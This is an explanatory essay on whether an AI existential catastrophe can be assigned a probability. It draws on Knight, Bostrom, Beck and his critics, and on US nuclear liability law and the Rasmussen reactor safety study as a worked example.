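# Probability estimates of AI existential risk and the claim that catastrophe is incalculable

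## What it means to call a catastrophe incalculable

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers in the field usually list nuclear war, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence among the possible causes. With AI, the fear is that people will build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them, or that someone will use such systems to do damage from which humanity never recovers. Many people who share this fear state a probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Figures of 5, 10 and 25 per cent are common, although people differ about which outcome they mean and over how many years.

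Others hold that a catastrophe of this size is incalculable, meaning that no one can foresee it, price it or compensate the people it harms. Some sociologists have made this claim about modern technology in general since the 1980s. Insurers make it about certain losses they decline to cover, and AI companies come close to it in legal filings such as Anthropic's prospectus for prospective investors.

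Some people hold both positions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term the definition that most later writers use, and explained why ordinary risk management fails here. People learned to live with car accidents, poisonous foods and epidemics by suffering them many times and adjusting. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error," Bostrom wrote, because the first error would leave no chance to try again. He added that markets will supply too little protection, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. He nevertheless thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and suspected that the best estimate was considerably higher. He called the 25 per cent figure his subjective opinion, and it covers every cause on his list, of which badly programmed superintelligence is only one.

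Bostrom says no one can learn about the event from experience, yet he gives a percentage for it. Perhaps the percentage is meaningless. Or perhaps "incalculable" means less than it seems to, and a person can consistently call a catastrophe incalculable and give its probability. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what a probability is and exactly what the sociologists and insurers say is missing.

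### Knight on risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the distinction that most of this debate still uses in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He wanted to explain why businesses make profits, and he began with hazards that ought not to produce any. A champagne maker knows that a fairly steady share of his bottles will burst, so he counts the breakage as a cost, like labour or glass, and his customers pay for it. The owner of a single building can't treat fire that way, but an insurer who covers thousands of buildings can, so the owner pays a small, certain premium instead of risking a large loss. If every hazard worked like this, competition would leave no profit, so profit must come from hazards that nobody can average out.

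Knight then sorted probability judgements by how people reach them. People can work out the chance that a perfect die shows a six by reasoning alone, without throwing the die. Knight called this *a priori* probability. They find the chance that a building burns by counting fires among similar buildings, and he called this statistical probability. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can weigh what he knows and reach a view, but his situation is so particular that he has no similar cases to count. Knight called such judgements estimates. He proposed to keep the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, by reasoning or by counting, and to use "uncertainty" where no one can form a group of sufficiently similar cases.

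By that test an AI catastrophe is clearly a case of uncertainty. Knight stressed that numbers still have a place under uncertainty, though writers who invoke him often imply otherwise. The manufacturer forms an estimate and a degree of confidence in it, and how boldly he acts depends on both. That confidence can be written as a fraction, as a fire rate can, but Knight denied that the fraction measures anything outside the manufacturer's head. He called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. A p(doom) of 10 per cent is an estimate of this kind. It has the same form as a fire rate but is not based on a record of past cases.

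Knight relaxed his distinction between risk and uncertainty by allowing that cases can be grouped by the person who judges them instead of by the type of event. A manager who has made many varied decisions has a record, which an employer can use to decide how far to trust the next one. A century later, the same idea underlies the interest in superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. But Knight also saw a limit to the use of even a known probability. He argued that a sensible person rarely treats a gamble as isolated, because other gambles will come along and the results will tend to even out, except when a decision puts the person's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction falls under that exception because it puts everyone's life at stake. Even if someone knew the chance was exactly 10 per cent, as certainly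 as the odds on a die, no one could turn it into a steady annual cost, because extinction would leave no later years over which to spread it.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Knight's contrast between the fraction in the head and the proportion in the world corresponds to two theories of what "probability" means. Under the simplest frequency theory, an event's probability is the proportion of cases in a reference class (the set of past cases one counts) in which the event occurred. Actuaries use probability in roughly this way. The theory has a well-known difficulty with events that happen only once. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. A presidential election in a given year and the end of the human species are also single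 cases.

The frequency of human extinction up to now is zero, and it would be zero in any history that contained somebody to calculate it. Bostrom makes a similar point about natural disasters. Even if they often wiped out life on Earth-like planets, the survivors would still find themselves on a planet where that had not happened, so their survival is weak evidence that the danger is small. One can try a wider reference class, such as extinct mammals or new weapons, but then the estimate depends on the class chosen. Knight also recognized this problem, noting that people can always form a class "if the bars are let down" and they accept a loose enough idea of similarity.

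The rival theory treats a probability as a degree of belief, or how confident a person is. Its main founders were the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the price they consider fair for a bet on it, without reference to how often such events have happened. For example, a woman who thinks £10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow assigns rain a probability of 10 per cent.

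Still, not every set of degrees of belief is rational. Suppose she gives one horse a 10 per cent chance of winning a race and another horse 5 per cent, but gives only 12 per cent to the event that one of the two wins. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each horse, for £10 and £5, and buy from her, for £12, a ticket on the pair, with each ticket paying £100 if it wins. If either horse wins, the £100 he owes her cancels the £100 she owes him. If neither wins, no one owes anything, so she loses £3 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and conclude that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, including the one she broke, that the chances of mutually exclusive events add up. Savage reached the same conclusion by starting from preferences. He showed that if a person's preferences among options meet certain consistency conditions, one can work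 out from them her probabilities and how much she values each outcome.

People can assign degrees of belief to unique events, and Bostrom uses probability in this sense, defining it as the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of those involved worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because what matters for a decision is what people know when they make it.

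The weakness of the theory is that consistency is easy to achieve. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a person could be 99.9 per cent sure of something absurd without breaking any rule. Ramsey proposed a stricter standard. He asked how confident someone should be that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and answered that the best degree of belief matches the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Forecasters now call this calibration. It is a sensible standard, but it requires many similar cases, so Knight's problem of the missing group arises again.

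Betting also fails to measure how likely someone thinks extinction is. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, but he could never have collected the money. A bet that pays only at extinction is worthless to its holder, however likely he thinks extinction is, so the amount he would pay for it doesn't show what he believes. One can instead ask what odds he considers fair without an actual bet, or look at what he would give up to make the disaster less likely, but both methods rely more on his word than a settled bet does.

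Someone can meaningfully say "10 per cent" to express how confident they are. Whether that estimate is defensible depends on their reasons for it, which are harder to test than a forecast of rain.

### Beck's thesis

The best-known argument that modern catastrophes cannot be calculated comes from Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist who published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. His argument starts with insurance. In the nineteenth century, when a machine crushed a worker's hand, the factory owner could say that the worker had been careless and must bear the loss himself. Insurance eased such disputes by making injuries a regular, payable cost of production. In a conversation recorded in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), Beck described insurance as "a technical means of handling huge conflicts". It also made people more willing to accept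 dangerous industries, because somebody would pay when things went wrong.

Beck thought that the hazards of the late twentieth century broke this arrangement. *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*, by the sociologists Chantraine and Cauchie, summarises his argument that nuclear power and large-scale chemistry create an uninsured society by removing the four pillars of risk calculation: compensation, limitation, security and calculation itself.

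Twenty years later, Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, described the new hazards in three terms, the first of which was de-localization. The hazards cross borders, as climate change does. They also stay hidden for long periods, as nuclear waste does, so nobody can say when the damage is complete. Their chains of causes are so long, as in a financial crisis, that nobody can assign blame confidently.

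By "incalculableness" Beck meant that these risks are fundamentally hypothetical and arise partly from what science does not know. His example was CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators. About forty-five years passed between their discovery and 1974, when the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. An insurer in 1950 would have omitted that danger entirely rather than underestimated it, because no one had yet proposed that it existed.

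Beck's last term was "non-compensatibility". Industrial societies tolerated accidents on the understanding that money could make up for the harm. Money cannot undo an irreversible change in the climate, so the aim has to shift from compensation to prevention, even where nobody has proved that the danger exists.

For Beck, the old arrangement ends where private insurers refuse cover. Engineers may say that a plant is safe, but if no insurer will cover its worst accident, then in his view the people with their own money at stake disagree. He had in mind nuclear power, where legislators stepped in to cap operators' liability. The test is attractive because the public can apply it without choosing between two sets of experts on technical grounds. But insurers may refuse cover for several reasons, and Beck tended to treat refusal as evidence that the risk could not be calculated.

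### The reply from Foucault's readers

The sharpest criticism of Beck has come from scholars influenced by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault used the word "governmentality" for the ways of thinking and practical techniques by which states and others govern people's conduct. Such techniques include insurance tables and scores that rank prisoners by how likely they are to reoffend.

The premise comes from François Ewald, a historian of insurance and former assistant to Foucault, who wrote in 1991, "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality." He added that anything can become a risk, depending on how one analyses the danger. In the earlier example of the crushed hand, a court sees a question of fault between two people, while an insurer sees the same injury as one of several hundred hand injuries he expects this year in a workforce of a given size. The insurer makes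 the injury a risk by placing it in a population and giving it a rate and a price.

Mitchell Dean (1999) concluded in *Risk, calculable and incalculable* that if risk is a way of putting events into calculable form so that someone can govern them, then calling a risk incalculable is a contradiction. It also makes no sense, on this view, to contrast an earlier society whose risks people could calculate with a later one whose risks they cannot. Dean's second proposition is that risk matters for what it "gets attached to", so the things to study are the particular forms of calculation and the programmes they serve.

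Historians have given Dean some support on the contrast between two ages, using a different argument. Lawrence Culver, in the collection by Culver and colleagues, argued to Beck that many people expected the end of civilisation at any moment during the Cuban missile crisis, and that the drills and evacuation plans of the Cold War staged a far larger danger than an airport security queue does. Culver concluded that if risk societies exist, the present one is not the first.

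Dean's central argument is weaker than it looks, though, because it relies on defining risk as something calculable. Beck could avoid it by speaking of incalculable *dangers* instead. Knight also limited "risk" to what people can measure, but he treated the rest as a coherent category, which he called uncertainty and used as the basis for a theory of profit. For Knight, a hazard is measurable only if there are enough similar cases, whereas Dean requires only that somebody have a technique for treating it as measurable, which is a much easier condition to meet. Anyone with a spreadsheet can give a probability for anything, and Dean's approach is much more useful for studying what people do with that probability than for judging whether it is right.

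Chantraine and Cauchie defend the approach on more practical grounds. They object that Beck tries to explain a whole epoch with one idea, treats all risks as alike in order to do so, and then decides for himself which ones are real. They prefer to study one setting at a time, in their case the Canadian prison, where staff assess each inmate's "criminogenic risks", the traits and circumstances supposed to lead him back to crime, and where the assessments affect how staff exercise power over him. One learns more about that kind of risk from the prison files than from a theory of modernity. In *Governmentality and Risk*, O'Malley (2008) likewise argues that risk takes many forms as a technique, with very different results for the people subjected to it.

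The most damaging objection to Beck from Pat O'Malley, an Australian criminologist, is factual. O'Malley (2013), in *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*, calls it a "crude binary" to suppose that people either have statistics or have virtually no way to calculate the future. Fire insurers traded profitably and with considerable stability well into the twentieth century without actuarial tables. Where tables exist, actuaries often use them as a guide and then make a business decision. On this account, Beck misunderstood the insurance practice on which he based his argument.

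Knight had noticed the same thing in 1921. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place with no weather records. He described the method as close to pure guesswork. Yet when the guesses were cautious and competent, the premiums covered the losses, because mistakes in one venture offset mistakes in another. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that American insurers coped reasonably well with the losses of 11 September 2001, which conflicts with much of what Beck had said.

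According to O'Malley, governing without statistics is also older than insurance and has recently taken new forms. Courts have long asked whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, which judges can decide without knowing how often such harms occur. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the eighteenth century of a "yoke of foresight" that prudent people must bear. After the attacks of 2001, the official American inquiry blamed a failure of imagination and recommended that government make imagination routine. O'Malley describes several techniques that meet this demand. One is preparedness, in which officials plan for a damaging event by imagining or rehearsing it, without relying on its probability. Under the precautionary principle, they may restrict an activity, or order more research into it, before anyone has proved that it does harm. Screening programs of a kind studied by the geographer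 Louise Amoore combine fragments of data without a theory of cause. For example, officials should look further at a passenger who paid cash, chose a certain meal and flew a certain route. O'Malley sees uncertainty as another means of governing, since in each case someone manages an uncertain future by a definite procedure.

### Beck's best answer

Beck had a better answer to these criticisms than his critics usually allow. To begin with, he agreed that risks are constructed, so Ewald's slogan is no objection to his view. "Risk means the anticipation of catastrophe," Beck said in 2006. He argued that once the attack or accident happens, it is a catastrophe and no longer a risk, and that without images, symbols and mass media, risks would be "nothing at all".

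Beck added a distinction between two kinds of anticipation. A fire insurer anticipates from experience. When a disaster could threaten everyone and there is no experience to draw on, planners have to take improbable scenarios seriously, and they rely instead on "imagination, suspicion, fiction, fear". Given this distinction, Beck would have predicted the new techniques that O'Malley catalogues. Both men think officials now rehearse and imagine disasters where they once counted past ones, but they disagree about whether to call that change a breakdown.

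The Lloyd's example also supports O'Malley less than it first appears to. An underwriter can profit from guesswork when he makes many unrelated guesses, none of which can ruin him. Neither condition holds for a hazard that could strike everywhere at once. Neither Knight's example of the coronation nor O'Malley's example of the fire offices shows that anyone could have covered a loss of that kind.

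Beck argued that institutions that promise security must keep claiming control, even over things that may not exist. His example was the 2003 Iraq war, which its leaders fought partly to prevent terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction, though nobody could know whether they would. He wrote that "Risk definition, essentially, is a power game", in which those who can define risks tend to increase the risks for others and reduce their own. This is close to the view of Foucault's readers, and a percentage for the end of the world may well be a bid for authority. But Beck also asks whether the danger exceeds the calculation that experts offer to contain it, a question that does not arise under Dean's definition.

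Beck's answer is incomplete, because he conceded that in the Iraq case the choice to do nothing rested on ignorance as much as the choice to invade. If so, ignorance alone can't settle what to do. Neither can a vivid picture of the worst outcome, since both choices have one. Bostrom had made a related argument against the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so the worst case of every act includes it, and the rule then implies that people should party "as if there were no tomorrow". He proposed instead to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. Following that rule requires judging which acts make disaster more or less likely, and such a judgement is already a rough, comparative probability. People who must act under uncertainty therefore can't avoid degrees of belief, though they may be able to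 leave them unstated.

### Three senses of "incalculable"

Much of the disagreement comes from the several meanings of "incalculable." A person who calls a catastrophe incalculable may mean that no probability for it is defensible, that the loss has no upper limit, or that no one can pay compensation for it. Beck's "incalculableness" and "non-compensatibility" combine these meanings, and an example with invented numbers shows how much they differ.

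Suppose everyone agrees, on excellent evidence, that a certain disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and would cost exactly 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost is a matter of one multiplication:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 dollars = 10 billion dollars a year.

If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a 1 trillion dollar loss, a fair price for insuring against it is 10 billion dollars a year plus expenses. But an insurer would be very foolish to sell the policy without access to 1 trillion dollars. The chance that the disaster happens within the first ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent, and by then the insurer would have collected at most 100 billion dollars to cover the loss.

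The risk is easier to insure if it is spread across a million factories, each with an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of a fire that costs 1 million dollars. The maximum loss is still 1 trillion dollars, and the expected loss is still 10 billion a year. But the insurer can expect about 10,000 fires a year, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the departure from that figure) of about 100 fires, or 100 million dollars. His losses fall between 9.7 and 10.3 billion in nearly every year, so a reserve of 11 billion would safely cover them. The single disaster would require about ninety times as much. The two cases have the same probability and expected cost, and differ only in whether the losses come separately or all at once. Insuring against the single disaster may be beyond any private company, though a state might manage it because it can tax and borrow.

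The expected loss can also be infinite even when the probability of every size of loss is known. Imagine a hazard with a 1 per cent yearly chance of costing more than 1 billion dollars, a 0.1 per cent chance of costing more than 10 billion, and so on, with the chance always inversely proportional to the loss. Losses between 1 and 10 billion dollars then add about 23 million dollars to the expected yearly cost, and each later tenfold range adds the same amount. If losses have no upper limit, these amounts add up to an infinite expected cost. Actual property losses have a ceiling. For extinction, the ceiling depends on ethics because, as Bostrom notes, the size of the harm depends on whether and how much one discounts the welfare of future generations.

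| Case | A defensible probability? | A bounded loss? | Someone able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One house fire | Yes, from records | Yes | Yes |
| A postponed coronation at Lloyd's | Only an underwriter's judgement | Yes, the sum on the policy | Yes |
| The 1 per cent, 1 trillion dollar disaster | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Perhaps a state |
| Ozone damage from CFCs, as of 1950 | No, nobody had thought of it | None known | Nobody had asked |
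| Human extinction | In dispute | Depends on the value of future people | No |

A risk can therefore be uninsurable and still have a probability. The trillion-dollar disaster shows this logically, and people in the insurance business describe their own limits in the same way. After the September 2001 attacks, the Geneva Association, an international think tank on insurance, warned that companies must consider the largest possible loss as well as the largest probable one. According to World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability*, the Association placed the risks that exceed private capacity "at the very end of the distributional function". A risk at the end of a distribution has a probability, typically a small one, and the difficulty the Association described was capacity. The economists Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, writing two years after the attacks, likewise attributed refusals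 of cover to the scale of the potential damage, and noted that governments are then likely to step in. Insurers also refuse cover for reasons unrelated to ignorance of the odds. Knight mentions moral hazard, the danger that a policyholder takes less care or even profits from the loss, as one reason fire policies in his day excluded much of the indirect damage to a business.

An insurance policy also does not prove that anyone has measured the risk, since Lloyd's covered the coronation without a known frequency to rely on.

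Beck's insurance test doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be left to file a claim or pay it. An insurer could sell cover against human extinction at any price without ever losing money, just as a bookmaker could safely take the eclipse bet of 1999. The insurer's decision to sell or refuse would therefore not be evidence of how likely extinction is. The test may still be informative for AI disasters that leave courts and creditors standing, but p(doom) is mostly about extinction.

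Bostrom therefore did not contradict himself. Even if a catastrophe would rule out trial and error, cause a loss greater than any sum of money and leave nobody to compensate, a person can still hold a degree of belief that it will happen. But those features don't support the 25 per cent figure. Defending it, or anyone's estimate of 10 per cent, requires explaining where the number came from.

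## Nuclear power: a capped liability and a calculated accident

Beck's main example was nuclear power, where he took the cap on operators' liability as a sign that nobody could calculate the risk. But nuclear power is also the industry where engineers first calculated a probability, part by part, for a catastrophe with almost no precedent. In the United States, the cap dates from 1957 and the full calculation from 1975.

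### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but a single accident could bring claims worth more than everything a company owned, and insurers offered only limited cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. Both houses passed it with little controversy or discussion, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*.

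Under the Act, reactor operators had to buy private liability insurance, at first 60 million dollars of it. Insurers formed pools to supply this cover, so that no single company carried the whole risk. The government promised up to 500 million dollars more. At 560 million the industry's liability ended, however great the damage. The NRC, in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, says that this ceiling helped to encourage private investment. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

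Congress later replaced the government's layer with one that the industry pays for. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the current sums. Each site carries 500 million dollars of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme owe up to 158 million dollars per reactor, wherever the accident happened. That adds 15 billion dollars. With a 5 per cent surcharge, liability is capped at a total of about 16.3 billion dollars.

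The owners would pay the 15 billion dollars in yearly instalments after an accident, with no fund set aside beforehand. *Price-Anderson Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) put the limit on these instalments at 19 million dollars per reactor. Any payment above the liability ceiling would need Congress's approval, and the Act does not name a source for the money. The scheme divides one loss among many payers, but it can't make losses predictable the way an insurer does by covering a million separate factories.

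Insurers agreed to cover reactors up to a limit. Ordinary liability policies exclude nuclear damage, and American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page describes a policy designed to cover it, up to 500 million dollars per site. In the mid-2000s, when the limit was 300 million, the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about 400,000 dollars, or one dollar for every 750 of cover. Insurers could set a price once the policy limited what they might lose. Some people now propose a similar arrangement for AI.

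### The worst accident, as estimated in 1957

Congress had good reason to think that the worst accident could cost far more than 560 million dollars. While the bill was pending, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an estimate of the possible damage. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740. They assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat in a typical location and estimated the harm from a worst-case accident. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the results as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and 7 billion dollars of property damage.

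The estimated property damage alone, 7 billion dollars, was more than twelve times the cap, so claimants could have recovered about 8 cents on the dollar. At today's prices, that damage would be roughly 80 billion dollars, about five times the present cap. A 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and 17 billion dollars in damage.

The researchers called such an accident extremely unlikely, but they had no way to calculate its probability. No commercial nuclear plant was yet operating in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked experts for their opinions instead. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the experts' answers came to around one in a million, and that the AEC nevertheless said no one would ever know the exact figure. The accident was therefore incalculable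 in two senses in 1957, because officials had only opinions about its probability and nobody had arranged to pay for most of the estimated loss.

WASH-740 published a worst case without a calculated probability, and Time magazine later wrote that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument by the industry's critics.

### Building a probability from parts

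By 1972 the AEC wanted a better answer, so it commissioned a study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC's historical article *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) acknowledges that AEC officials hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Sixty people worked on the study for three years at a cost of about 4 million dollars. The newly created NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400.

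The accident that mattered most was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts because the cooling has failed. American plants of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without one. If the chance of a melt were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in 200 reactor-years would still be about 82 per cent, so the record could not distinguish that rate from 1 in a million.

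Rasmussen's team therefore divided the accident into smaller failures that had happened often enough to count, using methods from the aerospace and defence industries. They began with an event tree, which starts from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches on whether the electric power works, whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. Each combination of outcomes is one path, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it.

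To find the chance that a particular system fails, the team worked in the other direction, with a fault tree. They illustrated it with the electricity supply for a reactor's safety systems. Those systems need alternating current (AC) for energy and direct current (DC) for the controls that switch the AC on. If either is missing, the systems have no power, so the engineer joins the two failures with an "OR gate" and adds their probabilities. With a chance of 0.001 for each,

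0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

Strictly, one should subtract the chance that both fail at once, but here that is only one in a million.

AC power fails only if the outside grid and the station's own diesel generators both fail. This calls for an "AND gate", at which the engineer multiplies. The team's example gives no numbers for this step, so suppose that the grid is down one time in 50 and the diesels fail to start one time in 20:

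0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

That is the AC figure used above. An engineer continues down each branch until it ends in something with a record of failures, such as a pump, a valve or an operator's mistake during maintenance. The engineer then puts the resulting probability back into the event tree. The team put the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per year. If the chance that the safety systems then lose power is 0.002, the chance of that whole path is 0.0001 × 0.002, or 1 in 5 million per year.

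The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, and this is the most dangerous assumption in the method. Suppose that one grid failure in ten comes from a flood that also drowns the diesels. The chance of losing both is then

0.02 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.0029,

nearly three times as high. The usual remedy, more backup, also stops working. A second, equally reliable set of diesels would cut the original 0.001 to 0.00005 if every failure were independent. With the flood in the calculation, the second set leaves the chance at about 0.002, because the water reaches both sets. Engineers call this a common mode or common cause failure, and Rasmussen's team spent much of its effort looking for such failures.

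The team had little data on how often even individual parts failed in nuclear plants, so they borrowed failure rates from coal and oil plants and from the chemical industry, and adjusted them for heat and radiation. Most of these rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The team used a computer to draw values from each range many times and see how much the final answer varied.

The team added up the paths and got a core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the chance of a melt would be 1 in 200 each year. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way, which puts the yearly chance per reactor between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. They calculated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The largest accident they reported would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability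 of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

The team reduced about 130,000 conceivable accident sequences to 78 that mattered, and conceded that it could not prove the list complete. A danger that nobody yet knew about, like the danger of CFCs in 1950, would not have appeared in any of the sequences. The team still wrote that its method did much to settle the usual "what if" questions about failures inside the plant, but it left sabotage out of the calculation.

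The NRC study's executive summary simplified the findings for the public by comparing reactors with fires, air crashes and hurricanes. It reported that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American population centre. The team said it was not judging what level of risk was acceptable, but the comparisons suited the AEC officials who had wanted proof that reactors were safe. The NRC later admitted in its own history that the summary's confidence hid the study's uncertainty.

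### The Lewis review

In response to fierce criticism of the study, the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including previous critics and defenders of the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978) judged the method sound and said the NRC should use it more. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They considered a factor of five too small but declined to give a replacement.

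One of their examples shows how much a technical choice could matter. Operators stop the nuclear reaction by inserting control rods, and Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three adjacent rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance for three is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred involves all the rods, the chance is one in a million. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

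√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The ordinary average of the same bounds is about one in 2 million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to prefer the first kind of average, or to take the lower bound seriously. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote. They preferred that analysts give only a range when the data were this poor.

The reviewers did not object to degrees of belief as such. They pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack express the opinions of experienced people and agree remarkably well with the results over many races. Engineers who know a type of valve may judge it similarly well. The reviewers worried about cases where nobody had any experience, such as the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel. They also noted that Rasmussen's experts had given opinions about individual steps, and that no one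 had simply stated a probability for the whole accident. A p(doom) is usually a single probability stated for the whole catastrophe, although some writers estimate the stages of an AI takeover separately and multiply them.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report from the contractor Science Applications, disputed that the direction of the error was unknown. It argued that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. The same firm had helped to quantify the original fault trees, so it was not a neutral judge. But the report agreed that the error bars were too narrow, and it put the factor at 13.

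The NRC responded in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreeing that the peer review had been inadequate. But it told a correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report without withdrawing its support for WASH-1400. That month, in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right but impossible to check.

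### The later record

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Lewis and colleagues had counted 659 reactor-years of operation by water-cooled reactors in the United States and abroad. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1 in 30.

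The accident nevertheless saved the reputation of WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, the Lewis reviewers had complained that the NRC still gave those findings too little weight. Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. So the study had been useful in ranking the dangers, whether or not its estimate of the overall accident frequency was right.

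The record since then allows a rough test of the frequency. Water-cooled reactors of the broad types in the study have now run for something like 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of core melts is 0.75. Four have occurred, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. (The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of a different type.) If the four were independent, the chance of seeing so many would be less than 1 in 100, and the study's figure would look much too low. But one earthquake and tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If those three count as one accident, the total is two, and the chance of at least two is about 1 in 6, which is unremarkable.

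The Fukushima accident also closely resembled the combination of failures at the AND gate in the fault tree above. The earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami flooded most of the diesel generators. Rasmussen's team had considered tidal waves and expected them to add little to the risk at American plants. The team had not studied Japanese plants, and it had examined only two American reactors in detail before extending the results to 100.

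Four melts in 15,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 3,750, just above the team's upper bound of 1 in 4,000. Counted as two accidents, they give a rate of 1 in 7,500, well below that bound. The record is strong evidence against a true rate of one in a million, which would have made the chance of two or more accidents about 1 in 9,000. It is also evidence against the suggestion that the study was too pessimistic by a factor of 12, at least for core melts. It can't confirm 1 in 20,000, partly because owners changed their plants after each accident, and in some cases because of the study itself. The record also provides almost no evidence about the accident that would kill 3,300 people. If its chance were one in a million per reactor-year, a thousand times the team's figure, the most likely number of such accidents by now would still be zero.

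The NRC revised the calculation in a successor study, NUREG-1150, and in 1989 set up a special committee to review that study, according to an NRC account of the review. The method, known as probabilistic risk assessment, now plays a major part in regulation, where the NRC combines its numbers with engineering judgement. Officials first wanted the probability to reassure the public, but it has proved more useful for deciding which pumps and procedures need attention.

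### Why the cap remained

Having a probability did not make the worst accident insurable. By the NRC study's own figures, an accident causing about 1 billion dollars of damage, well above the 560 million dollar cap of the time, had a chance of about one in a million per reactor per year. For 100 reactors that is 1 in 10,000. The most expensive accident would cost 14 billion dollars, with a chance of one in a billion, so its expected cost was

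14,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 14 dollars per reactor per year.

Even if insurers had distrusted the study and multiplied its figure by a thousand, the price would have been only 14,000 dollars a year plus expenses, which any power company could afford. The obstacle, as with the imaginary trillion-dollar disaster, was that the seller would have needed the whole 14 billion dollars from the first year. Doubt about the probability was another reason for caution, and the Lewis review showed that it was justified.

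Beck was therefore right that the law stepped in where private insurance ended, but the cap is poor evidence that nobody could calculate the probability of an accident. Congress set it before anyone had calculated one, and kept a cap afterwards. The cap leaves losses above the ceiling with the people an accident harms, unless Congress votes to pay them.

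## Hurricanes and terrorism: pricing losses that past records could not predict

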